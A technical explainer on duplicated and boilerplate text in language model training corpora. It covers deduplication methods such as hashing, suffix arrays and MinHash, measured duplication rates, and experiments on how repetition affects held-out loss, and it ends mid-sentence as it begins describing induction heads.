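# How duplicated and boilerplate training text affects what language models learn and what interpretability research finds

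## What is duplicated and boilerplate text, and how much of it do language models read?

A large language model is a program that learns to predict text from a training corpus, a collection of web pages, books, scientific papers and computer code that often totals trillions of words. Much of that text is repeated across documents. News sites reprint the same agency story, travel sites reuse one advert with thousands of different city names, and programmers paste the same licence at the top of many files. Duplicated text, in the broad sense, is text that appears more than once in a corpus. Boilerplate is standard wording that recurs across otherwise different documents, such as licences, navigation menus and sign-up notices. Most corpus builders now use deduplication, a filtering step that removes or down-weights repeated text before training. Plenty of repeated text remains even after this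 step removes a great deal of it.

The duplicated and boilerplate text that remains can waste computing power during training. It can also mislead interpretability researchers, who try to work out what goes on inside a trained model. They run text through the model and record what its parts do, and they usually draw that text from the same sort of corpus as the training data. If some part responds strongly to software licences, that may be evidence about how the model works, or it may only reflect how many software licences were in the sample.

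### How text becomes weights

A model does not work on words as such. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are short words, pieces of longer words or punctuation marks. Given a run of tokens, the model puts a probability on every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next place. Training compares that forecast with the token that really came next. If the model gave the true token probability p, its loss there is −log p, which comes to about 0.7 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for one in a hundred. The next-token loss of a document x is the average over its n predictions:

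ℓ(x; θ) = −(1/n) Σ log p_θ(next token | tokens before it)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per weight. Each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. A training step averages the gradients of a batch of documents, then lowers each weight slightly if its averaged entry is positive and raises it slightly if the entry is negative.

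The repeat count R is the number of times a model trains on the same document. Over a whole run, training aims to minimise Σ R·ℓ(x), where ℓ(x) is the loss on document x and the sum has one term for each distinct document, so extra copies give that document extra weight. A page with R = 1,000 contributes a gradient a thousand times, while an ordinary page contributes one once. The later gradients are usually smaller, because the loss on the page falls as the model learns to predict it, but each copy still takes up space in a batch that other text could have used.

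A language model's weights are arranged in a stack of layers. For each token, the model carries a vector (a list of numbers) up through the stack, and every layer adds to it using two kinds of component, attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention head scores each earlier token for relevance to the current one and brings over a mixture of the information at those positions, weighted by the scores. An MLP layer transforms the vector at each position separately. The vector that the model computes at one layer for one token is called an activation. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, trained models with 1.5 billion weights, which is small by current standards. These models had 24 layers, 32 attention heads in each layer and vectors of 2,048 numbers.

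### Kinds of repetition

The simplest case is the exact duplicate, a passage or document that recurs word for word. In *What's in My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2024) counted repeated documents in ten corpora. In OSCAR, a collection of web text, the most frequent one is a forum notice that begins "In order to login you must be registered", which occurs 1.8 million times. Many of OSCAR's top duplicates are automatic replies from websites that blocked the crawler.

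Near-duplicates are texts that differ only in small ways. Lee and colleagues found a news item that opens "MINEOLA, N.Y. - New York officials say" in one copy and "(AP) - New York officials say" in another, with the rest identical. People made those copies, but near-duplicates in web text are more often made by a machine filling in the slots of a fixed template. For example, one page in C4, a widely used corpus of filtered web pages, advertises flights from Halifax to Basel. Another page has the same advert with Maui and Dubrovnik and a different number of flights a week. Pages from the same template are near-duplicates if the slots are short, but if the slots hold whole paragraphs, the pages have little in common besides the template.

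Boilerplate inside unique documents is harder to deal with, because the documents themselves are worth keeping. C4's builders removed all exact duplicate documents, but Elazar and colleagues still counted about 784,000 occurrences in it of "You can follow any responses to this entry through", a line that blog software prints under different posts. In The Stack, a corpus of source code, a fragment that points to the download site for JavaScript packages occurs about 1.4 billion times.

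Then there are semantic duplicates, which have the same meaning in different words or another language. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, made some on purpose: they took 1,000 educational web pages and had Google's translation service put them into Chinese, French and German. An English page and its Chinese version share almost no strings, so the question is whether a model treats them as the same lesson. The team computed the gradient g of the loss for each page and compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles:

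sim(x, x′) = ⟨g(x), g(x′)⟩ / (‖g(x)‖ ‖g(x′)‖)

Language dominated the gradients in weaker models, where a page's gradient was often no closer to its translation's than to an unrelated English page's. In more capable models, the gradients of a page and its translation aligned. Kazdan and colleagues therefore propose a definition of duplicate that depends on the model: x and x′ are effective duplicates, to within ε, if sim(x, x′) ≥ 1 − ε. They measured the alignment, but they only inferred that semantic duplicates harm training the way exact ones do, because they could not train models large enough to test this and used exact repeats as a worst-case stand-in.

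### How deduplication works

The deduplication method that uses the least compute calculates a hash of each document, a short fingerprint that is the same for identical text, and keeps one document per fingerprint. It misses copies that differ by even one comma.

To find repeated passages inside documents, Lee and colleagues join the entire corpus into one long string and build a suffix array. A suffix is the stretch from some position to the end of the string. The suffixes of "banana" are banana, anana, nana, ana, na and a, which start at positions 1 to 6. The suffix array lists these positions in the alphabetical order of their suffixes: 6, 4, 2, 1, 5, 3. Sorting places suffixes that begin with the same passage next to each other. For example, the suffixes at positions 4 and 2, "ana" and "anana", share their first three letters, so "ana" must occur twice. Comparing each suffix with the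 next in a single pass down the list finds every repeat in the corpus.

The method needs a minimum match length, or it would delete common phrases such as "on the other hand". Lee and colleagues plotted how often passages of each length recur and found that the curve bends at about 10 tokens. They checked matches of 25 tokens by hand, found no false positives, and doubled the minimum to 50 to be safe. For C4, which is 350 gigabytes, the array took up 1.5 terabytes and took just under 12 hours to build on one large machine, which is very little compute compared with training.

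Exact matching still breaks on templates, where a new city name interrupts the text every few words. For these, most pipelines use MinHash. It represents a document as the set of its overlapping word-sequences, usually five words long, and measures the overlap between two sets A and B by their Jaccard similarity:

J = |A∩B| / |A∪B|

A billion documents make about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs, far too many to compare directly. MinHash reduces the work by hashing each document's word-sequences to random-looking numbers and keeping only the smallest. If A and B are the sets of word-sequences in two documents, every distinct sequence in the two sets is equally likely to have the smallest hash. The two minima match exactly when that sequence is in both documents, which has probability |A∩B| / |A∪B|, the Jaccard similarity J. Repeating this with many hash functions gives each document a signature that can be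 compared in place of the full text, and the share of minima that match between two signatures estimates J.

Banding then picks out the likely pairs without comparing all of them. It divides the signature into r bands of b hashes each and counts two documents as a candidate pair if they agree on every hash in at least one band. One band agrees with probability J^b, all r bands fail with probability (1 − J^b)^r, and so

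P(candidate) = 1 − (1 − J^b)^r

Lee and colleagues chose b = 20 and r = 450, which requires 9,000 hashes per document. A pair at J = 0.5 then becomes a candidate about 0.04% of the time, a pair at 0.67 about 13%, and a pair at 0.8 more than 99%. A slower check accepts a candidate pair as a match only if its true Jaccard similarity and its edit similarity are both above 0.8. Edit similarity is higher when fewer insertions, deletions and substitutions are needed to turn one text into the other. The pipeline links matching documents into clusters and keeps one document from each.

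The choice of b and r determines how similar two files must be to have a good chance of matching. *OpenCoder* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) reports using 2,048 hashes for source code, in 16 bands of 128. Under the formula, two files would then need a Jaccard similarity of about 0.98, or be nearly identical, to have an even chance of a match. With 128 bands of 16, the required similarity drops to about 0.72, near what other pipelines use. The published order may be a mistake. If it isn't, the stricter threshold would help explain why this step removed only 6% of file volume.

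MinHash deduplication can miss boilerplate shared by files that otherwise differ. Suppose two source files share a licence of 400 word-sequences and each has 100 others of its own. Then |A∩B| = 400 and |A∪B| = 400 + 100 + 100 = 600, so J = 400/600 = 0.67. This is below the common threshold of 0.8, and also below the 0.7 that *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) gives for a large code corpus. Both files can therefore stay in the corpus, even though the licence makes up four fifths of each. In the same way, ten thousand such files can leave ten thousand copies of the licence, because no pair is similar enough to reach the threshold.

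The pipeline can also make the opposite mistake and delete original code. If two files share s word-sequences and each has u unique ones, J = s/(s + 2u). With the same 400-sequence licence and only 40 word-sequences of original code per file, J = 400/480 = 0.83, and the pipeline deletes one of the files. A document-level threshold can't separate these cases well, because J is a single score for the licence and the code together.

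A substring pass handles the licence directly, since 400 word-sequences is far more than 50 tokens, but not every pipeline has one. *Git History Is a Pangenome* (Chopra, 2026) recounts that the builders of RefinedWeb, a web corpus from 2023, ran such a pass after MinHash and removed 18% of what remained. For code, Huang and colleagues found copyright notices at the top of more than 15% of files and wrote a narrower rule that strips them from the opening comments.

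The methods above don't remove semantic duplicates. Finding those requires an embedding model, a network that turns each document into a vector so that documents with similar content get vectors in similar directions. The pipeline searches for each document's nearest neighbours by cosine similarity and drops one member of any pair above a threshold. SemDeDup and D4 are two such methods. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language model theory, describes D4 as selecting documents for variety as well as for lack of overlap. It also mentions a gentler alternative, SoftDedup, which lowers the weight of common text instead of deleting it.

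Setting the similarity threshold is difficult because two pages on the same subject can have similar embeddings without meaning the same thing. Kazdan and colleagues embedded about 190 million educational web pages from an already deduplicated corpus and measured how similar each page was to its nearest neighbour in samples of increasing size. The similarity rose along a smooth curve up to about a million pages, but much faster beyond ten million. In a corpus of machine-written text, it departed from the smooth curve at about a tenth of the size. Pages in large corpora are evidently more similar to their nearest neighbours than small samples would suggest, but the measurement doesn't show how many of those neighbours a human reader would call duplicates.

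### How much repetition people have measured

Lee and colleagues gave the first careful figures, for four English datasets:

| Dataset | Contents | Examples that are near-duplicates | Tokens inside an exact repeat of 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | filtered web pages | 3.04% | 7.18% |
| RealNews | news articles | 13.63% | 19.4% |
| LM1B | single sentences of news | 4.86% | 0.76% |
| Wiki-40B | English Wikipedia | 0.39% | 2.76% |

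LM1B scores low in the last column because 90% of its examples are shorter than 50 tokens. The figures for C4 and RealNews deserve more attention because their builders had already tried to remove duplicates. C4's builders removed repeated paragraphs by hash, and RealNews's builders compared the first 100 characters of each article. One 61-word passage of wedding advice, which begins "by combining fantastic ideas, interesting arrangements", still appeared 61,036 times in C4's training data. It starts in mid-sentence, so perhaps the words before it varied from page to page, giving each paragraph a different hash. Most near-duplicate clusters in C4 were pairs, but 280 of them had more than 5,000 members and the largest had 250,933. Lee and colleagues also report that models trained on the deduplicated data emitted memorized text about ten times less often.

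Later studies report much higher figures, partly because they count duplicates differently. Elazar and colleagues report that duplicates make up over 60% of the documents in The Pile, an early open corpus, and about 50% of those in RedPajama, another open corpus. These figures include every document in a duplicate group, even the one that a deduplicator would keep. In The Pile, 139 million documents fall into 64.6 million such groups, so about 74 million documents, or 35% of the corpus, are surplus copies. The average group has just over two documents, which fits the cause of the duplication, since The Pile's builders deliberately included some sources more than once.

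Source code repeats more than prose does. Crista Lopes and colleagues found in *DéjàVu* (2017) that 94% of JavaScript files on the code-sharing site GitHub were exact copies of the other 6%. The share was 73% for C++, 71% for Python and 40% for Java. Programmers copy whole projects to work on them, and many include copies of the libraries they depend on in their own projects. Duplication was still common in 2024, when Huang and colleagues found that nearly 75% of code files were exact duplicates.

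Those counts describe snapshots, which contain one version of each project. Newer training sets for code also include each project's history, so that a model can learn how programmers change a program, and almost everything in a history is a near-duplicate. Chopra measured 306 randomly chosen public projects and found that a typical history holds the equivalent of 19 copies of the current code. In 25 mature projects, the median was 89. Deduplication by hash removes almost none of this, since each edit produces a new file. MinHash at a threshold of 0.7 reduces it to about two copies, but the widely used script that Chopra tested keeps whichever version comes first in its input. For about half of all files, that was not the current version.

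Chopra also measured how much duplicated text remains in ordinary snapshots after file-level deduplication. In the median project, 4.5% of the source code was in passages of at least 128 bytes that also occur in another file of the same project. This is a lower bound because it excludes passages shared between projects, such as licences.

### What current corpora remove, and what they repeat on purpose

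Little is publicly known about the training data of the leading commercial models. Elazar and colleagues complained that the developers of GPT-4 and PaLM 2 disclosed almost nothing about theirs. The best recent account is *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. It documents each step from the raw crawl to the final training mix.

The team began with 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Filters for spam, language, quality and repetition within a document cut the collection from 252.6 billion documents to just under 39 billion. Hashing then marked 67% of those as exact duplicates, leaving 12.8 billion. Many of the duplicates exist because the archive visits the same sites repeatedly. MinHash removed 23% of the remainder, leaving 9.8 billion. A substring pass then marked any passage of 500 bytes or more that occurred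 several times, along with short scraps between two such passages. This removed 14% of all the text but hardly changed the number of documents. The removed text was mostly headers, footers and other boilerplate inside pages that remained after the first two rounds of deduplication.

Some repetition remains even after this. The team split the corpus into 32 parts for MinHash and 57 for the substring pass and processed each part separately. The substring pass keeps at least one occurrence of every passage, so a footer that began with millions of copies can remain once in each part, or 57 times in all. Every copy of a passage shorter than 500 bytes can also remain, which includes most menu lines and the blog notice from C4. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* that heavily deduplicated corpora in general still contain near-duplicates,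 paraphrased templates and pages with the same information.

After removing accidental duplicates, the Olmo team deliberately repeated some of the remaining web text. They sorted it into 480 bins, by 24 topics and 20 quality levels, and chose how often the model should train on each bin, up to seven times. In their example, the lowest-quality 40% of the text is dropped and the top 5% appears seven times, so that 5% takes up as much of training as 35% of the pool would without repetition. The final mix, which also includes code, papers and other sources, contains 5.9 trillion tokens.

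The team measured quality with a small classifier trained to give high scores to text that resembles instruction data, chatbot conversations and popular explanations from an internet forum. So Olmo 3 trains on repeated text, but the repeats are mostly explanatory prose rather than the login notices and flight adverts found in an unfiltered crawl.

The Olmo report acknowledges that deduplication discards information. Earlier work had found that the number of copies of a document is a weak sign of its quality, presumably because people copy what they find useful, and deduplication erases that number. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a corpus of European Portuguese, preserves it. It uses MinHash to cluster near-duplicates, keeps one document per cluster, and gives that document a weight that grows with the size of the cluster, so that anyone who trains on the corpus can restore some of the original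 repetition. The paper calls this rehydration. It caps the weight for very large clusters, which it treats as a sign of spam or boilerplate. The level of the cap is a matter of judgement, since a much-loved poem and a cookie notice can both form very large clusters.

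## What does repeated text cost a model during training?

Repeated text takes up space in training batches that new text could have used. If that were its only effect, a model that spent 10% of its training on copies would end up about as good as one trained on 10% less text, which is a small loss. Controlled experiments since 2022 have found losses several times larger in some cases and almost no loss in others, depending mainly on how many times each passage recurs and how much text is repeated in total.

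These experiments measure held-out loss, the average next-token loss on text that the researchers kept out of training. A model can memorize a repeated page and bring its loss on that page close to zero without getting better at predicting other text. Held-out loss falls only if the model has learned something that helps it predict text it hasn't trained on.

### A small sample repeated many times

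For *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained models of many sizes on 100 billion tokens each. In the main experiment, 90% of the tokens came from text that the model saw once, and the other 10% were copies of a small sample. The team varied the size of the sample but kept its share at 10%, so every model read the same amount of repeated text. For example, a sample of 1 billion tokens would appear 10 times, and a sample of 10 million tokens would appear 1,000 times.

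The damage was greatest when text was repeated a moderate number of times. For a model with 800 million weights, the worst case was repeating a sample of about 100 million tokens, or 0.1% of the total, 100 times. This raised the model's held-out loss nearly to that of a model with 340 million weights trained without the repeated text (the abstract gives 400 million, or half the size). Repeating a larger sample a few times did little harm, as did repeating a tiny one thousands of times.

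The number of repeats that did harm also depended on model size. At 122 repeats, models with up to about 100 million weights showed almost no damage, and models with around a billion weights showed the most. At 1,220 repeats, much smaller models were damaged too. Models with 10 million to 100 million weights did only as well as clean models 0.55 times their size, while a model with a billion weights did as well as a clean one 0.8 times its size.

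Statisticians call this pattern double descent, in which error on new data falls, rises and then falls again as a model gets larger or trains for longer. When 90% of the tokens were repeats, held-out loss followed this pattern within single training runs, with the rise coming midway through. With 50% repeats, the loss hit a long plateau instead of rising. Both the rise and the plateau occurred as the loss on the repeated sample approached zero, when the model had nearly finished memorizing it. Developers could track the loss on text they suspect is duplicated and treat a fall toward zero as a warning sign.

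Hernandez and colleagues offer a rough calculation of why a model would sacrifice so much for a small sample. A model with 800 million weights typically has a loss of about 2.0 per token, one with 400 million about 2.2, and perfectly memorized text has a loss of zero. Suppose the larger model memorizes the repeated 10% and predicts everything else as badly as the smaller one. Its average training loss is then

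0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98

which is slightly better than 2.0. Training minimises the average, so it favours the trade even though the model gets worse at all new text.

Memorizing repeated text takes up much of a model's capacity only between two extremes. If 5% of the data appears twice, there is too much repeated text, seen too few times, for the model to memorize. If 0.01% appears 1,000 times, the model memorizes it easily, but so little text takes up hardly any capacity. Between these extremes, there is little enough repeated text to memorize but enough to fill much of the model's capacity.

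Reducing the loss by 2.0 nats on each of 100 million tokens requires storing about 290 million bits. If that uses the equivalent of 400 million weights, each weight stores about 0.7 bits, which is at least plausible. But the team did not find the weights that stored the text, and it presents this explanation as a hypothesis. It also found that the damage was especially severe for copying and the attention heads that perform it, which the next section covers.

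Some of the damage remains after a model forgets the repeated text. The team took a model from the worst setting with 50% repeats, which performed like a model a tenth of its size trained without repeats, and trained it further on Python code. Models given this further training soon forgot the repeated sample, but this one still did worse on Python than one trained on Python from scratch. The difference was equivalent to a 1.6-fold reduction in model size.

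### The cost in compute

All of these models trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the small ones saw far more text per weight than the large ones. Developers now usually increase the amount of text with the size of the model. A common reference point is the "Chinchilla" rule, named after a 2022 model from DeepMind, which recommends about 20 tokens per weight. Chudnovsky and colleagues repeated the experiment on that basis. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so for a model with N weights and T tokens, the compute C is

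C ≈ 6NT = 120 · OT · N²

where OT is the number of tokens as a multiple of the Chinchilla amount. Choosing N and OT settles both the number of tokens and the compute. With the repeated share fixed at 10%, the only thing left to vary is the repeat count R.

The team trained models of six sizes, from 34 million to 344 million weights, on educational web pages. At OT = 1, a model with N weights reads 20N tokens, and 10% of them, or 2N, are repeated text. The largest model therefore read 688 million repeated tokens out of about 6.9 billion. Its held-out loss was worst at about R = 155, when the repeated text came from a pool of about 4.4 million tokens, or a few thousand web pages. The smallest model's loss was worst with a pool of about 50,000 tokens repeated about 1,400 times.

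Across the whole set of runs, the worst repeat count followed

R_peak = 2.31 × 10¹⁰ · N^−0.96

so a model ten times larger reaches its worst point at about a ninth as many repeats. Training for longer or shorter had little effect on where the peak was. The abstract describes the most damaging amount of repeated text as growing faster than compute, but the fitted exponent on compute is 0.93, so it grows slightly more slowly. It does outgrow the total number of training tokens.

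At the peak, held-out loss was between 1.0% and 4.2% above that of a clean run, which sounds minor. To see what it meant in compute, the team fitted a curve to six clean runs:

L(C) = 2.365 + 6.647 × 10⁵ · C^−0.317

The first number is a floor that the loss stays above, however much compute is used. For the largest model, the curve gives a loss about 0.56 above the floor, and repetition raised that to about 0.64. The increase is under 3% of the total loss, but the curve is so shallow here that a run without repetition would reach the same loss with 67% of the compute. Repeated text made up a tenth of the tokens and wasted about a third of the compute for the largest model and 19% for the smallest.

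The 67% comes from a curve with three constants fitted to six points, and the team trained only one model per setting, so it cannot tell how much results vary by chance between runs. The team treats the 67% as an estimate and the peak at middle repeat counts as the more reliable result. Hernandez and colleagues had already found this peak with different models, data and budgets.

### Why copies do more harm than wasted space

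An average of measurements shows how copies can do more damage than their share of the data suggests. Suppose someone averages 100 measurements whose errors are independent, each with a variance of 1. The average has a variance of 1/100. Now suppose that there are only 90 separate measurements plus one that was entered ten times by mistake. Ten independent errors would add up to a variance of 10, but the ten copies share one error, so their sum is ten times that error and has a variance of 100. The average now has a variance of

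(90 + 100) / 100² = 0.019

which is what about 53 independent measurements would give. Copies were 10% of the data, and they cost nearly half its value.

Chudnovsky and colleagues work out the same effect for linear regression, a method that predicts an outcome as a weighted sum of features. In their version the outcome depends on some features that the learner never sees, and those act as noise. The training set has n unique examples and d others that appear r times each. All r copies of an example have the same hidden features, so they share one noise term. Let C_u and C_d be the matrices XᵀX for the visible features X of the unique and repeated examples. Repetition multiplies the repeated block's weight in the fit by r but its noise by r². The expected test loss is proportional to

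1 + tr[(C_u + rC_d)⁻¹ (C_u + r²C_d) (C_u + rC_d)⁻¹]

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If the r copies were r new examples, the middle factor would have r in place of r², and the trace would reduce to that of (C_u + rC_d)⁻¹, which shrinks as r grows.

The harm from repetition fades at very high repeat counts. It wouldn't fade in the averaging example, because every copy pulls on the same number. But a regression has many coefficients, and one repeated example can distort them in only one direction. If the number of repeated rows stays fixed, more copies of each example mean fewer distinct examples, and so fewer distorted directions. The damage is greatest when each repeated example has enough copies to outweigh the other data and there are still many such examples. The team's simulations reproduce this peak, and simulated learners with more features reach it at larger pools,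 as the larger language models did.

The regression has no layers or attention heads, so this kind of peak doesn't depend on anything specific to language models. Language models may still lose performance for a different reason. The regression does worse because it fits quirks of a few examples as if they were general rules, whereas Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the language model runs short of capacity. Both explanations could be true, and neither experiment was designed to distinguish them.

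### Repeating the whole corpus

A different line of work repeats everything equally, as a developer might when good text runs out. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, found that up to about four epochs, or passes over a corpus, are almost as good as the same amount of new text. In their formula, R passes over U unique tokens are worth

U · (1 + R* · (1 − e^(−(R−1)/R*)))

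tokens of new text, where R* is a constant that they fitted at about 15. Four passes then count as 3.7. Further passes add less and less, and no number of them is ever worth more than about 16.

So four copies of every page are nearly free, while a hundred copies of a thousandth of the corpus can make a model perform like one half its size. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, put much of the difference down to one ratio:

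z = (R − 1) · N / U

The ratio z is the number of extra passes divided by the number of unique tokens per weight. In the experiments, repeated text raised the loss by about 0.02 · z^1.07 bits per byte compared with new text. A model trained for four passes on a total of 20 tokens per weight has 5 unique tokens per weight, so z is 3/5, or 0.6, and the extra loss is about 0.01 bits per byte, which is hard to notice. In the worst case for the model with 344 million weights, z for the repeated pool alone is about 12,000.

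The formula does not extend to very high repeat counts. It rises without limit as z grows, so it cannot describe the recovery seen there. Even in tests that stopped at 32 repeats, it overstated the damage about fourfold when Chai and Xiong repeated only part of the data.

Several papers from 2026 also dispute Muennighoff and colleagues' prediction that extra passes eventually stop helping but never do harm. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports that held-out loss starts to rise after too many repeats, both in general training and in fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data). Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) found the same in hundreds of models in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*. Their formula keeps the benefit of repeated tokens and adds a separate penalty for overfitting. In its simplest form, the penalty is P ·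 z, where P is a constant and z = (R − 1) · N / U.

The two formulas lead to different advice. To compare them, Lovelace and colleagues used each formula to choose a model for the same data and compute, then trained both models. With 500 million unique tokens and their largest budget, the model from Muennighoff and colleagues' formula had 950 million weights, trained for seven passes, and reached a perplexity of 19.3. (Perplexity is e raised to the loss, so lower is better.) The model from the new formula had 2.2 billion weights, trained for three passes, and reached 17.7. Lovelace and colleagues trace the older advice to a baseline that Muennighoff and colleagues borrowed from another team's experiments and that explained 71% of the variation in their own single-pass runs. Refitting the baseline to those runs raised this to 99%.

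Repetition also did much less damage with stronger weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. Raising weight decay from the usual 0.1 to 1.0 cut the overfitting constant P by about 70%, but made the loss slightly worse when no data was repeated. Weight decay discourages a model from fitting quirks of individual examples, so this result is consistent with the regression account.

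Chai and Xiong compared each repeated run with runs on new text and found that a token in a second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a new token. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of new ones after about 2.7 · (D/N)^0.24 passes, where D is the total number of training tokens and N is the number of weights. That is four or five passes at 20 tokens per weight and about ten at 300. By this measure, repeating Olmo 3's best web text up to seven times looks acceptable, since a model with 7 billion weights sees over 800 tokens per weight in that training mix. However, that ratio is beyond the range Chai and Xiong tested.

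If the corpus stays the same size, larger models do best with fewer passes over it. On 1 billion unique tokens, the best number of passes was about 15 for a model with 127 million weights and fewer than four for one with 2 billion. For web text, the best number stayed near four when the corpus grew in proportion to the model.

The effect of repetition also depends on the kind of text and how the copies are spaced. Source code did best with about three passes, and Chai and Xiong found that heavy repetition generally does more harm when the text is more predictable. Boilerplate is very predictable, so it may be among the worst things to repeat, but they compared whole sources, such as books and code, and did not test boilerplate separately. Repeating each block of text several times in a row was far worse than returning to it once per pass, and raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte.

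*Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that repeating data can even be better than adding more when fine-tuning on long worked-out reasoning. This training aims to teach a way of answering, and held-out loss on web text matters less.

### When deduplication removes too much

If a few copies are nearly harmless, removing all of them brings little benefit, and it can make a corpus worse. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) found this while building FineWeb, a large open web corpus described in *The FineWeb Datasets*. They first removed near-duplicates across more than 90 snapshots of Common Crawl together, and models trained on the result were hardly better than models trained on data that had not been deduplicated.

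The problem showed up in one snapshot from 2013, which lost more than 90% of its text when it was deduplicated against the other snapshots. The team trained one model on the remaining text and another on the removed text, which it first deduplicated only against itself. The second model did better. The remaining text contained more adverts, keyword lists and badly formatted pages. A decent page that stays online for years appears in many snapshots, so the procedure removed most of its old copies but kept junk that appeared only once.

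The team then deduplicated each snapshot separately, which worked much better. This removes huge clusters of copies within a single snapshot, though a page can still recur dozens of times across the corpus. The team concluded that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from removing those clusters. But the experiment changed the quality of the text along with the number of copies, so it shows only that the repeated pages were more useful for training than the unique pages that replaced them, not that repetition itself was harmless.

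### Copies that are not exact

The training experiments so far used exact copies, but much of the repetition left in a filtered corpus is inexact. How much this inexact repetition harms a model depends on how far the model treats two versions of a text as the same.

Schäfer, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of duplicating single tokens in *On the Effect of (Near) Duplicate Subwords in Language Modelling*. Tokenizers give separate entries to "now" and "Now", or to a word with and without a space before it. Variants like these, together with plurals, make up 43% of GPT-4's vocabulary. A model starts with no information that they are related. To measure the greatest possible harm from this duplication, they gave every token in a vocabulary of 16,000 an exact duplicate and chose between the two at random each time the token occurred.

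The model learned most of the equivalence between twins on its own. Its perplexity was 22.7, compared with 21.9 for a model trained on the original vocabulary. A model trained on only half the data, which therefore saw each token as often as the first model saw each twin, reached 25.3. With the doubled vocabulary, the model needed about 17% more data. The vectors it learned for a pair of twins had an average cosine similarity of about 0.8, with higher values for common tokens. When the team fine-tuned the model on language tasks using only one twin of each pair, it did equally well with the other twin.

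Real variants behaved differently. Their vectors had a similarity of only about 0.4, and when Schäfer and colleagues merged them into single tokens, performance fell by as much as if the model had trained on 5% to 10% less data. Merging can remove useful information, since a capital letter can mark the start of a sentence and a missing space can mean that "he" is the end of "breathe". The models had about 100 million weights and were trained on English books, and the experiment merged tokens rather than documents. But the result is a reason not to assume that two texts are redundant because they look alike.

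Whole documents can be redundant without looking alike, as with the translated pages whose gradients align in stronger models. Kazdan and colleagues also found that this alignment develops during training and that larger models reach it in fewer steps.

They turn this into a formula for how much a corpus is really worth. Suppose that a model trains on n documents drawn at random from K equally common meanings, so that any two documents share a meaning with probability 1/K. Let ρ be the share of the variation in gradients that comes from a document's meaning, with the rest coming from its wording. Documents with the same meaning then have partly correlated gradients, and the average of all n gradients is as noisy as an average of only

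n_eff = n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)/K)

independent ones. Take a billion documents with 100 million distinct meanings. For a weak model that responds only to wording, ρ is 0 and all billion count. At ρ = 0.1 they are worth about 500 million, and at ρ = 1 about 91 million. However large n becomes, n_eff can't exceed K/ρ. The same corpus therefore shrinks as the model improves. Large corpora may have a further problem, since the similarity between neighbouring pages rose so sharply beyond ten million pages that K probably grows more slowly than n.

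Kazdan and colleagues trained models on documents drawn repeatedly from pools of 100,000 to 100 million pages. The smallest models had normal losses even with small pools, but losses got increasingly worse than normal as models grew larger. A developer who tests a corpus only on small models could therefore miss the problem. A correction based on compute and pool size, with three fitted constants, predicted the losses to within 0.8% on average.

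These runs use exact copies, for which ρ is 1 at every model size, so they can't show whether translations and paraphrases use up a pool in the same way. Chai and Xiong's ratio z would give the same pattern without reference to meaning, because a larger model trained on 20 tokens per weight makes more passes over the same pool and has more weights for each unique token.

### From small models to large ones

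Almost all of the models in these experiments had fewer than 3 billion weights, far below the largest models in use, and extending the trends to larger models gives odd results. Hernandez and colleagues extrapolated theirs to models with hundreds of billions of weights and found that seeing data just twice could do significant damage, assuming training on only 100 billion tokens. They point out that real models of this size train on more tokens, which should help them avoid the worst of the damage.

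The peak law from Chudnovsky and colleagues breaks down at about 62 billion weights, where it gives the most damaging repeat count as 1, meaning no repetition. The team acknowledges that the law can't hold for very large models and offers it as a guide only within the range it tested.

Even within that range, the exponent depends on whether the count of weights includes the vocabulary tables. These tables store about 150,000 tokens and take up most of the weights in these small models. Outside them, the smallest model has only 4.9 million of its 34 million weights, and the largest has 169 million of its 344 million. The largest model is therefore about 10 times the size of the smallest by the total count, but 34 times without the tables. Using only those two models, the exponent would be about −0.95 by the first count and −0.62 by the second. Vocabulary tables are a small part of large models,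 so the choice of count affects forecasts for them. At 70 billion weights, the published law gives a worst repeat count of about 1, and the alternative without the tables gives about 4.

Chudnovsky and colleagues may also have overestimated the wasted compute for models trained in the usual way, because they used a weight decay of 0.01, a tenth of the level that Lovelace and colleagues call standard. Their estimate is too high for such models if stronger weight decay protects against repeated samples as well as it does against repeated corpora.

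Passages in real corpora also repeat different numbers of times. The 61-word piece of wedding advice that appeared 61,036 times in C4 amounts to about 3.7 million words, less than a hundredth of one percent of the corpus, and a model can memorize it with very little capacity. If the peak exists in large models too, passages like that one probably raise held-out loss only a little. Clusters that have a moderate number of copies, and that together contain enough text to take up much of a model's capacity, would raise it more.

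## Does repetition build or damage the attention heads that copy text?

Repetition can build or damage these heads, depending mainly on where the repeats are. A model can lower its loss on a phrase that recurs within one document by copying from the earlier occurrence, and training strengthens the attention heads that do this. When a whole document recurs across the corpus, the model can instead lower its loss by storing the text in its weights. Hernandez and colleagues found that repeated documents harmed copying more than they harmed the model's predictions in general.

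### How two heads copy a name

The copying mechanism is best known from Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. Suppose a model's context, the run of text it can use for its next prediction, is "Mr Dursley met Mrs D". A tokenizer might cut this into

Mr | D | urs | ley | met | Mrs | D

The next token is probably "urs". Two heads in different layers can work this out:

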